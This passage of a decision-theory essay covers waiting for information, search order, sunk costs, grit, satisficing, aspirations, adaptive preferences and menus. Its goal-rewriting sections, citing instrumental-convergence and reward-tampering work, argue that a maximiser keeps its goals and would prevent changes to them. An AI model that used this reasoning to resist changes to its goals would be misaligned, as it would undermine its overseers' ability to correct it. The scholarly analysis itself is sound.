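Sometimes an agent can get information by waiting, but this delays its decision. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies this for the development of wilderness. Nobody can restore the land after building over it, but if people wait, they can still develop it later, when they may know more about its value. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) explains that in Arrow and Fisher's model the information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Arrow and Fisher showed that the prospect of this information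 strengthens the case for postponing development. The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose the agent in the worked example can wait one period to find out whether the one-step expansion will work. The only loss is that waiting reduces the utility of whatever it does afterwards by a tenth. It gets 90 if the expansion will work and 36 if it won't, so the expected utility of waiting is 36 + 54p.

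| Chance of success | Fallback now | Invest now | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 27.8 | 38.7 | fallback |
| 0.15 | 40 | 35.4 | 44.1 | wait |
| 0.30 | 40 | 46.8 | 52.2 | wait |
| 0.60 | 40 | 69.6 | 68.4 | invest |

At p = 0.3, investing passes the break-even test, but waiting is better by 5.4, because the information adds 10.1 to the value of waiting and the delay subtracts only 4.7. At p = 0.15, investing fails the test and the agent would otherwise take its fallback, but it should wait here too. The option of waiting replaces the single break-even point at 0.21 with a range from about 0.07 to 0.55 in which the agent should wait.

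So the value of waiting can count against giving up as well as against investing, depending on which steps the agent can't take back. It can't recover the 4 units it puts into an expansion that fails, or the 10 units it spends on its other ends. If a failed expansion returned its 4 units, investing immediately would be worth 58 at p = 0.3, and the agent would have no reason to wait. The OECD similarly notes that in public projects, benefits can be lost for good, but so can money spent on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet.

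Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty*, apply this kind of reasoning to firms deciding when to buy equipment, hire workers or develop products. A firm that turns down a profitable project may be waiting to learn more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how Dixit and Pindyck's option value relates to the older idea of quasi-option value. In Arrow and Fisher's version, the decision-maker is neutral about risk, so the value of waiting doesn't come from risk aversion. An agent may also want to keep its options open because of a different kind of uncertainty, about what it will prefer later.

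Waiting helps only if the agent learns something and the opportunity lasts. If another buyer has an even chance of taking the opportunity in the meantime, waiting at p = 0.3 is worth only 44.1, so the agent should invest now. If the only way to find out whether an expansion will work is to start it, the agent learns nothing by waiting and should look for a cheap first step, like the 2-unit test.

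### Which route to try first

An agent with several uncertain routes to its goal must also decide what order to try them in. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a version of this problem in which Pandora faces several closed boxes. She knows the cost of opening each box and the probabilities of its possible rewards, but not which reward it holds. She opens the boxes one at a time, stops when she likes, and keeps only the best reward she has found.

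Weitzman gives each box a number z, its *reservation price*. If there is no delay between opening a box and getting its contents, z is the solution to

cost = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where x is the reward and E stands for the expected value. If Pandora already had a reward of exactly z, the expected improvement from opening the box would just cover its cost. The rule is to open the box with the highest z first, and to stop once the best reward so far exceeds the z of every closed box.

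For a route that either yields a reward R with probability p or yields nothing, z = R − cost/p. Suppose an agent with no fallback has two such routes. Route R costs 2 and has a 0.1 chance of yielding 50, so z = 50 − 20 = 30. Route S costs 2 and has a 0.5 chance of yielding 20, so z = 20 − 4 = 16. On its own, S has an expected gain of 8 and R only 3. Even so, the agent should try R first:

- R first: −2 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 8 = 10.2
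- S first: −2 + 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × 3 = 10.0

The 21 in the second line is the value of having 20 in hand and still trying R, which is worth doing because 20 is below R's reservation price. An agent that starts with S will therefore always go on to try R. The two orders differ in value only because an agent that starts with R can skip S if R succeeds, which saves 2 with a probability of 0.1.

The advantage is small here, as it is in Weitzman's own example. A research department can develop two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use at most one. Alpha is cheaper and quicker to develop, and has a higher expected reward, a higher minimum and less variance. On its own, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. Yet starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha, because omega has a one-in-five chance of a saving so large that alpha would no longer be needed. The survey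 *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains a similar case in terms of information: after opening the better-looking box, the searcher would open the other whatever she had found.

More generally, how far the poorer outcomes fall below z doesn't affect a box's place in the order. Pandora can always come back to a safe, modest option, so the reason to open a particular box now is the chance that it will end the search. If every route leads to the same prize, the rule is simply to try the one with the highest chance of success per unit of cost.

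An agent with a fallback can also use the reservation price to decide which routes to ignore. If the agent had a guaranteed 17, it should try R but never S, since S would cost 2 for an even chance of gaining 3.

Weitzman acknowledges that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions. The rewards must be independent, so that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. Pandora must know the costs, care only about expected value, and be able to return to any earlier reward. She can't open two boxes at once, stop partway through opening one, or collect anything before the search ends. The rule also fails if her budget doesn't cover opening every box. For example, an agent with only 2 units to spend on the two routes above should choose S.

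Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows that reservation prices still give the best order for many of the ways a searcher might learn as she goes. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box*, lets the searcher take a box without looking inside, and finds that this can change both the order and the stopping point. Many real investments can also be made without testing first.

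### Sunk costs and first failures

Weitzman's stopping rule depends on the best reward so far and the boxes that remain, not on what Pandora has already paid. A person who counts those payments as a reason to continue commits the *sunk cost* fallacy. In the staged example, the agent has 8 units left after an unfavourable test. It can stop and get 32, or spend 2 more on an expansion that it knows will fail and get 24. Neither choice recovers the 2 units it spent on the test.

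Past spending can still make it rational to continue, because it often reduces the remaining cost. Suppose the 4-unit expansion comes in two instalments with no test in between. After the first instalment, stopping is worth 32 and completing is worth 24 + 76p, so the agent should continue if p is above about 0.11, half the level it needed at the start. If bad news has cut its chance of success from 30% to 15%, it should finish a project that it would not start at 15%. The agent is comparing only future costs and benefits, so it isn't committing the sunk cost fallacy, although it may appear to be from outside.

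The opposite error is to stop at the first failure. The agent that was choosing between a grant, a course and a business can apply for the 1-unit grant first and take the course, with its 30% chance of success, only if refused. This plan is worth 49.6, compared with 46.8 for the course alone. After a refusal, the agent has 9 units. Giving up would bring 36, but taking the course is worth 44, so an agent that gives up because its first attempt failed loses 8. (The order of the two makes no difference here, because any success brings the agent to exactly 16 units, however much it has spent.)

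This assumes that the refusal is no evidence about the agent's chances on the course. If the weakness behind the refusal would also make the agent fail on the course, the agent should lower its estimate, and stop if the estimate falls below 20%. Whether to go on after a failure therefore depends mostly on how much the agent learns from it about the remaining routes.

### How much bad news should make an agent quit

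People pursuing hard goals often can't tell how much a setback reveals about their chances. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) argue that many people who quit still have their willpower and still value the goal, but have lost confidence that more effort will be enough. On this view, grit is partly a way of responding to evidence. They ask whether grit can be rational for someone who has other good options.

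Their answer is the *Evidential Threshold account*. An evidential threshold is how compelling new evidence must be before a person changes her mind. Morton and Paul hold that the same evidence can often support more than one reasonable conclusion, especially about distant and uncertain goals, so reasonable people can have different thresholds. Concerns about truth, such as accuracy, first rule out unreasonable thresholds. Practical concerns can then favour one of those that remain, and someone who has committed to a difficult goal has reason to adopt a high threshold, because even a temporary loss of confidence could make her quit.

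A student who hasn't chosen a subject might reasonably drop English after one disastrous paper. Once she has committed to physics, a single bad exam should not be enough to convince her she can't do it. She should still take the exam seriously by changing how she studies and tracking her later results, and she should lower her expectations sharply if enough of those are bad. Morton and Paul reject the idea that she should refuse to reconsider, since quitting is often right. They also reject the idea that she should privately expect to fail while acting on hope, which they think makes little sense when she has a lot to lose by failing and has good alternatives.

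A higher threshold doesn't justify pursuing a goal that was hopeless from the start. An adult who has tried many times and never run a mile in under ten minutes can't justify training to be a world-class runner by resolving to become one, because she already has compelling evidence that she would fail.

Morton and Paul argue that someone disposed to abandon a goal as soon as another option has higher expected utility could complete difficult projects only with a good deal of luck, because such projects usually go through periods when success looks unlikely. This is their reply to the objection that a maximiser should follow its evidence. In their own statement of the objection, abandoning the goal at that point is "rationally required" if only expectations and values matter.

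This reply is more convincing about people than about maximisers. A maximiser expects setbacks and discounts them accordingly. Suppose 80% of novelists who eventually succeed have their first manuscript rejected, as do 95% of those who never succeed. A rejection should then lower a novelist's chance of success from 30% to only about 27%. If setbacks push the estimate below the break-even point, continuing is worse by the maximiser's own standards. By Good's theorem, a policy of ignoring such evidence can't have had higher expected utility at the outset either, provided the agent updates correctly and the evidence is free.

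People don't reliably meet that condition. Someone who overreacts to rejection may do better with a high threshold, just as a person who always runs late may do better with a fast clock. Morton and Paul's appeal to reasonable disagreement is harder to fit into expected-utility theory. Two maximisers may start with different probabilities, including different estimates of how likely a given setback is on the way to success or failure. But each one's starting probabilities determine how it should respond to that setback, so committing to a goal can't change the response. Morton and Paul prefer to state their account in terms of outright belief, and suggest that anyone who finds it implausible for degrees of confidence should conclude that we can't do without belief. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) makes the related objection that it is hard, on their account, to coordinate deliberation before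 a commitment with deliberation after it. The physics student, for example, can foresee that she will soon discount the kind of evidence she is now using to choose.

Morton and Paul don't recommend grit to everyone. A student with little money who stays in a course and fails it may lose his funding and have to leave college, so he may do better to keep a low threshold and drop the course early. They cite the psychologist Claude Steele's account of Princeton advisers who suggested that students struggling in organic chemistry drop the course and retake it another way. Most white and Asian students took the advice, while black students more often persisted and got grades that put their admission to medical school at risk. This is an anecdote, and Morton and Paul say the question needs more research.

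The break-even formula leads to the same advice without any special rule about evidence, because the chance of success needed to justify continuing rises as the position after a failure gets worse. If stopping is worth 40 and success 100, the student should continue with a 25% chance of success if failure would leave him with 24, but he needs a chance above 40% if failure would leave him with nothing. Two students with the same goal and the same exam results can therefore both be right, one to persist and the other to quit, if failure would leave them in different positions.

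## Giving up, lowering or rewriting the goal

An agent that abandons a goal still values it. A maximiser would seldom choose to rewrite the goal as well, even if that might seem to leave it better off, because it has to judge the change by the utility function it has when it decides.

### How a maximiser scores a rewrite

The agent in the earlier example has 10 units. Its threshold goal needs 16 units and is worth 100, and its other ends bring 4 per unit. If it could rewrite its utility function so that spending at least 10 units on its other ends counted as complete success, with a utility of 100, it could fully satisfy the new function without getting any more units.

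| Choice | Value by its present utility function | Value by the function it will have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal, take the fallback | 40 | 40 |
| Keep the goal, invest with p = 0.5 | 62 | 62 |
| Rewrite the goal, take the fallback | 40 | 100 |

A maximiser decides by the middle column. Rewriting the goal leads to the same use of the same 10 units as the fallback, so it is worth 40, and the agent should invest instead. The agent could just as easily have written 1,000 in the last column as 100, so the 100 is no evidence of an improvement. The zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so numbers from two different functions can't be compared.

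The general argument resembles the proof of Good's theorem. Let u be the present function and u′ the new one. After a rewrite, the agent will choose whichever option is best by u′. Call that option a′. If it keeps u, it can still choose a′, and it will choose something else only if that is better by u. So

max over a of EU(a) ≥ EU(a′),

where the agent calculates both sides with u. Judged by its present function, keeping the goal can't be worse than rewriting it, as long as the rewrite has no effects except through the agent's later choices.

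When p is only 0.1, the agent takes its fallback, so keeping the goal and rewriting it are both worth 40. Any chance that the goal will come within reach makes keeping it better. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will give the agent 6 more units before it spends the ones it has. With those extra units, it will get 100 if it has kept its goal. If it has rewritten the goal, it will put the units to other uses, which are worth at most 64 by its present function. Keeping the goal is worth at least 3.6 more. A maximiser's usual response to a hopeless goal is to stop spending on it but continue to value it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds a similar bias towards keeping desires even among agents whose desires are selected at random.

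Some goal-directed agents would score the options differently. An agent that judges each period by the utility function it has in that period, then adds up the results, would choose by the last column. Its best plan would be to adopt the easiest goal it could find. Another kind of agent always acts on its present function but does not allow for that function changing. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of an agent that moves rocks to a goal area while rocks are rewarded, then clears them away to make room when the reward switches to diamonds. A maximiser that foresaw the switch would have taken it into account from the start.

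### When a rewrite pays

According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, if an agent plans with its current reward function and that function is "private, state-based, and uninformative", the agent has reason only to preserve it. Roughly, these conditions mean that nobody else responds to the function, it scores only the state of the world, and it gives the agent no information about anything else. If one of them fails, the agent may have reason to rewrite its goal.

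Suppose the owner of the baker's building can tell how much a buyer wants it. He asks $300,000 from a desperate buyer but would take $220,000 from a lukewarm one. If the baker could lower her utility for owning the building from 1 to 0.5, she would get the lower price and still buy, because 0.5 is more than the 0.3 she assigns to the refit. Her present utility function would still value owning the building at 1. But if she rewrote her goal so that she no longer wanted the building at all, she would spend the money on the refit instead.

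People can also pay an agent to change its goal. If someone offers the agent in the worked example 3 units to stop valuing its threshold goal, accepting leaves it with 13 units to spend on its other ends, worth 52 by its present function. It should accept if an expansion has a 10% chance of succeeding, but not if the chance is 50%, because investing is then worth 62.

Keeping a goal can leave an agent worse off even if nobody else knows about it. Suppose longing for the threshold goal distracts the agent, so each unit it spends on other ends brings 3.5 instead of 4. The fallback is then worth 35, and rewriting the goal is worth 40. With an even chance of success, the distraction hardly matters, because investing is still worth 60.5. The agent also doesn't need to rewrite the goal if stopping work on it would end the distraction.

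Finally, an agent may value having its goals satisfied, whatever they are. Suppose this adds 50 to its utility. Rewriting the goal now is then worth 40 + 50 = 90. Investing gives an even chance of 150 or 24, which is worth 87, so rewriting now is slightly better if the agent can't do it later. If it can still rewrite its goal after a failure, it will get 74 instead of 24 when it fails, and investing is worth 112. So as long as it can change its goal later, even an agent that cares this much about being satisfied should try first and rewrite the goal only if it fails.

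An agent can also change its goal because it has learned something. If the baker spends a month on surveys and insurance quotes and finds that she no longer wants the building, she may have learned what owning one is like. She would be wrong to guard against changes of this kind.

Many apparent rewrites of a goal are changes of plan. If the baker wants to own the building only because a landlord could evict her, a thirty-year lease might serve her as well. She can replace one goal with the other without changing her utility function, because owning the building was never a final goal.

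### The timing argument

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent can give up its goals and still be perfectly rational about means. They dispute part of the *instrumental convergence* claim, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. Its proponents often count keeping one's goals among those means, because an agent that keeps a goal is more likely to achieve it.

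Southan and colleagues distinguish *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to an end, from *ends-rationality*, choosing ends on the basis of reasons. They set ends-rationality aside because proponents of instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality.

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the ends it has.
2. An agent that has dropped an end no longer has it.
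3. So when it later neglects the means to that end, it isn't neglecting the means to any end it has.
4. Dropping the end therefore involves no failure of means-rationality.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day to preserve this goal, she will lose it overnight and never finish the wall. She paints all day without pressing the button, and on the second day she does something else. She worked towards her goal for as long as she had it, so it is hard to find a day on which she was irrational.

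The obvious reply is that Marian still wants a blue wall when she decides whether to press the button. She knows the wall won't be blue unless she presses it, so pressing it is a necessary means to an end she has at that moment, and she doesn't press it.

Southan and colleagues respond that keeping the goal is a special case. An agent is normally irrational if it makes sure that it will lack something it needs to achieve its goal. But if it will lack the goal itself, it will never fail to achieve a goal while it has that goal. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent to achieve it, and they don't predict that rational agents will drop their goals. They claim only that means-rationality doesn't forbid doing so.

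This response doesn't seem to work, because failing to achieve a goal is not what makes an agent means-irrational. Suppose a woman intends to catch the six o'clock train and knows she will oversleep without an alarm, but doesn't set one. She is irrational that evening, even if it turns out that a strike cancelled the train. Someone who sets two alarms and misses the train because of a flood has failed without being irrational. So even if Marian never fails to achieve a goal she has, she may have been irrational when she ignored the button.

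Whether a maximiser loses anything by giving up a goal depends on what its utility function ranks. If Marian assigns 1 to the wall being blue and 0 to its staying white, pressing the button is worth 1 and not pressing it is worth 0, whatever she will want tomorrow. If she values only getting whatever she wants at the time, she loses nothing by giving up the goal. Some human desires are like this. A man who craves coffee at eleven every morning usually wouldn't mind losing the craving. The timing argument is right about goals of this kind, but an agent's final goals need not be like that.

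The argument is also stronger for intentions, because the wide-scope reading of the means-end norm lets Marian comply by ceasing to intend to paint. But if she only drops the intention, she will still prefer a blue wall to a white one and will have a reason to form the intention again.

Looking for a particular moment at which Marian was irrational may also be a mistake. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment. For example, a man who wants to write a book may have a good reason each morning to do something else, since one day makes no difference, and reach old age without having written it. If Tenenbaum is right, an agent could be irrational in how it treats a goal over two days even if what it does each day looks fine on its own.

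### Settling for good enough

Maximising takes information that people often don't have. Simon's agent manages without it by using an adjustable standard, which he called an aspiration level. A maximiser also has a level at which it will stop searching, so we can ask when it would lower that level.

Suppose a woman selling her house expects each offer to be anywhere from $200,000 to $300,000, with every amount equally likely. Waiting for an offer costs her $500. Her reservation price in Weitzman's sense is $290,000, because the expected improvement on that price from one more offer is (300 − 290)² / 200 = 0.5 thousand dollars, or $500, which equals the cost of waiting. She should refuse anything lower. If she has refused nine offers, the calculation for the tenth is the same, so the failures alone give her no reason to settle for less.

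She should lower her reservation price to $270,000 if the offers convince her that the range is really $180,000 to $280,000. She should also lower it if time is running out. If only two more offers will come, and she can't go back to one she has refused, she should accept about $262,000 or more. If only one more will come, she should accept $249,500 or more. So a maximiser lowers its standard when it learns that its prospects are worse than it thought or when it has fewer chances left, but not just because it is disappointed.

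Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, denies that people who settle for good enough are really making this calculation. He defines *satisficing* as a rule for stopping a search once the searcher finds a satisfactory option. The seller above stops because she expects further searching to cost more than it brings in. A satisficer might accept the same offer because it is satisfactory, without needing to know the probabilities.

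Satisficing is useful when the probabilities are hard to find out. Someone choosing toothpaste could try to work out exactly when comparing brands stops being worth the trouble, but that is a search too, and it may take more effort than any difference between the brands is worth. Schmidtz thinks the case for satisficing is stronger when little is at stake and when people know exactly what they are looking for. The more they know about the available options, the more reason they have to look for the best one.

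Schmidtz justifies satisficing by its place in a larger plan. A person who spends a year finding the perfect house may have a worse life than one who takes a good house after a month, because the search takes time and energy from everything else. He calls the best result within one part of life a *local* optimum and the best result for life as a whole a *global* one. Someone aiming for the global optimum will often settle for less than the local one.

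But satisficing can't justify picking the worse of two known options. The philosopher Michael Slote argued that it can be rational to choose an option one knows to be inferior if it is good enough. Schmidtz replies with the example of a seller who gets two satisfactory offers at once, for $200,000 and $210,000, and prefers the larger. Because both offers are satisfactory, being satisfactory can't be a reason to take the smaller one.

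People can revise their standards up or down. A buyer who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes may conclude that she was too pessimistic and keep looking with a higher standard. Another, who set out to find the best house available within a month, may be so disappointed after two weeks that she takes the first one that meets her "plummeting aspiration level". Both buyers are responding to evidence about the market, as the maximising seller does when she learns that the range of offers is lower than she thought.

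Constant revision has its own drawbacks. Schmidtz points out that someone who moves house every month keeps paying to move and never gets the benefit of better housing. An agent that keeps investing in changing its constraints, without ever using what it gains, is in the same position. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, suggest that the human tendency to stick with chosen goals serves to save mental effort, protect the current task from interference and keep people motivated when no reward is in sight. Because human attention is limited, these advantages give people a reason to reconsider their goals less often than an ideal maximiser would.

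A maximiser can also face a problem that has no best option. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so fast that, whatever day he picks, he would do better to wait one more day. If he always waits, he will never drink it. He can solve the problem by adding a constraint, such as a rule that he must drink the wine by the end of the year. Drinking it a day after that deadline would be better still, but picking some date is better than waiting forever. An agent with an open-ended goal could face the same difficulty if it lived forever and always gained by investing a little longer before using its resources.

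### Wanting less on purpose

Satisficing is a way of pursuing an end, and it doesn't limit how large the end is. Someone who will settle for nothing less than a million dollars by thirty may still be a satisficer. Schmidtz uses *moderation* to mean wanting less in the first place. Unlike lowering a standard during a search, cultivating moderate preferences can amount to rewriting a goal, so we might expect Schmidtz to need reasons for it that a maximiser would reject.

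A maximiser could accept most of his reasons. He takes from Slote the example of a woman who wants to be as good a lawyer as her mother, but not as good as she could possibly be. She might limit her ambition this way because a greater one would leave her too little time for her children or her health. She might also concentrate better on a goal she can reach, and aim higher later. She may know how to become as good as her mother but have no idea how to become the best possible lawyer. And if trying to match her mother's superstar partner would be a waste of time, she may end up a better lawyer by copying her mother.

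In each case, she judges the smaller ambition by how well her life as a whole will go. If a good life is her final goal, her career ambitions are means to it, and she can change them without changing her utility function. If being the best possible lawyer is itself one of her final goals, the same considerations can still favour a smaller ambition, but only if the gains elsewhere make up for the loss, as measured by her present utility function.

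Schmidtz also allows that someone might simply prefer moderation and for that reason choose the more moderate of two satisfactory options. She would still be choosing what she prefers, so a maximiser's utility function could represent this preference like any other.

Schmidtz is puzzled that people's standards for a satisfactory life tend to rise with their expectations. It makes sense to aim higher as more becomes attainable, but he finds it harder to see why people should also become dissatisfied with what used to be enough. He suggests that they may be psychologically incapable of aiming higher without becoming dissatisfied.

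### When aspirations affect utility

If people's aspirations affect how good an outcome is for them, they have a reason to manage those aspirations. The agent in the worked example has no such reason. Several economists have modelled how people manage their aspirations in this way.

Golman and Loewenstein (2012), in *Expectations and Aspirations*, start from a problem with models in which people judge outcomes against a single reference point. In these models, anyone who raises her reference point to motivate herself immediately turns her present position into a loss. People should therefore avoid ambitious goals, but psychologists find that they often set goals they don't expect to reach.

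Golman and Loewenstein therefore use two reference points. People feel gains and losses relative to what they have or expect, and they are most sensitive to changes near the level they aspire to. If x is the outcome, r₀ the present position and r* the aspiration, all measured in ordinary consumption utility, a gain brings extra satisfaction of

v(x − r*) − v(r₀ − r*),

where v is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at zero. Losses count for more, by a constant factor. Someone who stays at r₀ gets zero from this formula whatever her aspiration is, so aiming higher doesn't hurt immediately.

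Suppose someone's satisfaction follows the curve in their illustration, v(s) = 10 / (1 + e^(−0.5s)), where s is her position minus her aspiration, and she can improve her position from 0 to 2. If she aspires to exactly 2, the improvement brings extra satisfaction of 2.3. If she aspires to 4, it brings 1.5, and if she aspires to 10, only 0.1. An aspiration far out of reach makes the attainable improvement feel almost worthless, and she would gain by lowering it. She wouldn't have to rewrite her utility function to do so, because the function already takes her aspiration as an input.

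The model also predicts that people whose attainable outcomes fall short of their aspirations will sometimes gamble or binge, because the S-shaped curve gets steeper as they approach the aspiration. An agent with a threshold goal behaves similarly, accepting odds that an agent with steady returns would refuse. Golman and Loewenstein suggest that the model helps explain why poor people in rich societies are more likely to play the lottery, although they acknowledge that economists have other explanations for each of these patterns.

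In *Aspirations and Inequality*, Genicot and Ray (2017) propose a theory in which the outcomes people see around them shape what they aspire to, and their aspirations in turn affect growth and inequality. They find that aspirations moderately above a person's current standard of living tend to encourage investment, while still higher ones may lead to frustration.

Suppose an agent has 10 units, each worth 4 utility, and gets a bonus of 30 if it reaches its aspiration level. It can buy more units, losing 7 utility for each. If it aspires to 10 units or fewer, it already has the bonus and buys nothing. If it aspires to 14, it buys four units, losing 28 and gaining 16 + 30 = 46. If it aspires to 20, it needs ten more units and would only break even, losing 70 and gaining 40 + 30 = 70. Above that level, it abandons the goal and buys nothing, as it would if it had no ambition.

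An agent that could choose its own aspiration in this example would set it at 10 and collect the bonus for nothing, ending up with a utility of 70. If it aspires to 14, its utility is only 58. So the higher aspiration leads to more investment but lower utility, and it can motivate the agent only if the agent can't easily lower it. That fits the view in Genicot and Ray's later review, *Aspirations and Economic Behavior* (2020), that a person's social environment largely determines what she aspires to. Whether people should want lower aspirations is a separate question from whether lower aspirations would make them invest more.

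### Choosing whatever is most like the goal

Someone who can't have what she wants may choose the nearest substitute. Guney, Richter and Tsur (2018), in *Aspiration-Based Choice*, give the example of shoppers who can't afford a luxury brand and buy a cheap counterfeit. They also cite experiments in which participants saw a desirable option they couldn't have, called a *phantom alternative*, and tended to choose the available option most similar to it.

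In Guney and colleagues' model, a person observes a set of alternatives Y but can choose only from a smaller set S. Her aspiration, a(Y), is the alternative she would choose if all of Y were available. She then chooses the member of S closest to a(Y), where distance represents her own judgement of similarity. They prove that a person's choices fit this model if the choices satisfy a few axioms. Her choices must be consistent when everything she observes is available, and when Y stays the same and only S changes. Unavailable alternatives may affect her choice only by changing her aspiration. The remaining axioms ensure that she has a single aspiration and that her choices vary continuously.

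Suppose the baker can refit her shop, with a utility of 0.3, or buy a small kiosk, with a utility of 0.25. If she knows of no other options, she chooses the refit. Then she sees that the building is for sale at a price she can't pay. If she now picks the affordable option most like owning the building, she may buy the kiosk, because she would own it.

A maximiser wouldn't switch to the kiosk, because its utility of 0.25 already includes whatever she likes about owning property and doesn't rise when a building she can't afford goes on sale. She could have reason to switch if she learned something new from the sale, for instance that property in the area was about to rise in value. Otherwise she would lose 0.05 in utility just to have something more like the building. The two kinds of agent choose alike if the distance between two options is the difference in their utilities, because the available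 option closest to the best one is then the best of those available. The maximiser is therefore a special case of the model.

In the model, people whose income falls still aspire to what they used to buy, and this pulls their choices towards it. After a rise in income, they can still afford what they used to buy, so it has no such effect. A shop can exploit this with a temporary sale, because customers who bought more at the low price may go on buying more after the price rises again. In a market where two firms each sell a high-quality and a low-quality good, Guney and colleagues find that the firms lose money on the high-quality good to attract rich buyers, whom poorer buyers then try to imitate. Compared with a market of ordinary maximisers, the distribution of welfare always shifts towards the rich.

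An observer can test these predictions only if he knows which unavailable options people had in mind. If he sees only the options they could choose, he can explain any choice within their budget by assuming a suitable aspiration. Firms that track online searches may have enough information, but an outsider who sees the baker buy a kiosk can't tell whether she was thinking of the building or just likes kiosks.

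### Preferences that adapt unnoticed

People's goals and standards can also change without their noticing, as the philosopher Jon Elster discussed in *Sour Grapes* (1983). His title refers to the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this *adaptive preference formation*, in which a person's preferences unintentionally shrink to fit what is feasible. He contrasted it with *character planning*, in which a person deliberately shapes her own desires. After the bank's refusal, a baker might plan her character by setting out to become content with renting. If she instead finds a year later that she never really cared for the building, her preferences may have adapted as the fox's did.

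The maximiser's calculation applies directly to character planning because it is deliberate. An agent doesn't choose its adaptive preferences, so it can't be blamed for calculating badly when it forms one. A maximiser that foresaw such a change, though, would treat it like any other threat to its goals and prevent it if it could do so without giving up too much.

The change can affect beliefs as well as desires. *Aspiration Traps* (Heifetz and Minelli, 2014) models people who make a major decision, such as how much education to get, without foreseeing how it will change their outlook. A decision is *self-justifying* if the person doesn't regret it once her attitudes have adjusted to it. An *aspiration trap* is a self-justifying decision that leaves her less happy than another self-justifying decision would have.

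In their example, a woman divides her working time between a safe activity and a risky one. The safe activity always yields 1 unit of consumption. The risky one yields 2 units in good times, but in bad times it yields only 0.1 if she has some education and nothing if she has none. Her utility is the logarithm of her consumption, and education costs her 0.01. The true chance of good times is 50%, but people in the model unconsciously become more optimistic when the good feeling from optimism outweighs the harm to their decisions.

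Without education, she correctly believes that the chance of good times is 50%, puts all her time into the safe activity and has a utility of 0. Given that belief, she expects that an education would have left her with a utility of about −0.009, so she has no regrets. With education, she comes to believe that the chance is 70%, spends 47% of her time on the risky activity and expects a utility of 0.09 after paying for her education. She has no regrets in this case either. Heifetz and Minelli conclude that the uneducated woman is in an aspiration trap.

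But the educated woman's 0.09 depends on her mistaken belief. At the true odds, her expected utility is about −0.09, which is worse than having no education. She is better off only if feeling hopeful is valuable in itself. The example still shows how someone can be satisfied with either of two lives but unable to compare them fairly, because in each life she judges the other with an outlook she would not have had there.

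That makes it hard to say which adaptive preferences are irrational. In a 1992 paper on sour grapes and character planning, Luc Bovens argued that it depends on how well the new preference fits with the person's other attitudes. The fox changes his mind about these grapes but keeps his old standards for judging grapes, whereas someone who plans her character well also changes the reasons behind her preference. On this view, the baker differs from the fox if she prefers renting because she has come to value being free to move.

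In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), Donald Bruckner argued that many preferences shaped by what is feasible are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal of a preference distinguishes these from the bad ones. This seems right in many ordinary cases. Most people's preferences about careers and places to live depend a good deal on what was available to them, and it would be strange to dismiss all those preferences for that reason.

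However, a person's appraisal may have adapted along with the preference. Before the change, the baker would judge contented renting by a utility function that assigns the building 1, and she would reject it. Afterwards she may approve of it sincerely and for good reasons. In Heifetz and Minelli's example, the educated and the uneducated woman would each approve of the life she has, so their approval can't settle which life is better.

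## Representing added options as a larger menu

Loosening a constraint changes what an agent can choose later, so an agent deciding whether to loosen one is choosing between sets of future options. Economists call sets of options *menus* when agents choose between them. If the baker takes on the catering, her menu in two years may include buying the building.

The simplest model gives a menu the value of its best member:

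V(A) = max over a in A of EU(a).

Suppose the baker's options are to do nothing (utility 0), buy a kiosk (0.25) or refit her shop (0.3). Her menu is worth 0.3. If the refit became impossible, it would be worth 0.25.

### Why adding options does no harm in the simplest model

Suppose menu B contains everything in menu A and perhaps more. Let a* be the best option in A. Since a* is also in B, the best option in B is at least as good as a*, so V(B) ≥ V(A). The proof assumes that the agent can find its best option without using time or other resources, and that a* is worth as much in B as in A. It also assumes that the agent will make the choice itself, with the same utility function it now uses to compare the menus.

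If the agent adds a single option x, the new menu is worth the larger of V(A) and EU(x). An option the agent would not choose adds nothing. An option better than the current best adds EU(x) − V(A), so its contribution depends on what is already on the menu. The refit adds 0.3 to a menu that only allows the baker to do nothing, but 0.05 to a menu that includes the kiosk. As a menu grows, the value of its best option never falls, so a given new option adds no more than it would have before, and sometimes less.

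A further resource can add more than the one before it. Suppose the baker needs both a larger loan and the council's permission to use the building as a bakery. If she gets only one, she still can't do what she wants with the building, and her menu is worth no more than before. Getting the other then adds the option of buying the building and using it as a bakery.

Investing in a constraint is a choice between menus, less the cost. In the worked example, the agent's menu is worth 40 with 10 units, 100 with 16 and 24 with 6. Spending 4 units on an expansion exchanges the first of these menus for a lottery between the other two, and at even odds the lottery is worth 62. If the cost is instead a loss of utility c, perhaps from tiring work, and a failed attempt leaves the old menu A intact, the agent should invest when

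p × [V(B) − V(A)] > c.

If no option in B is better than the best option in A, the left-hand side is zero, and the agent should give up nothing to add B, however many options it contains.

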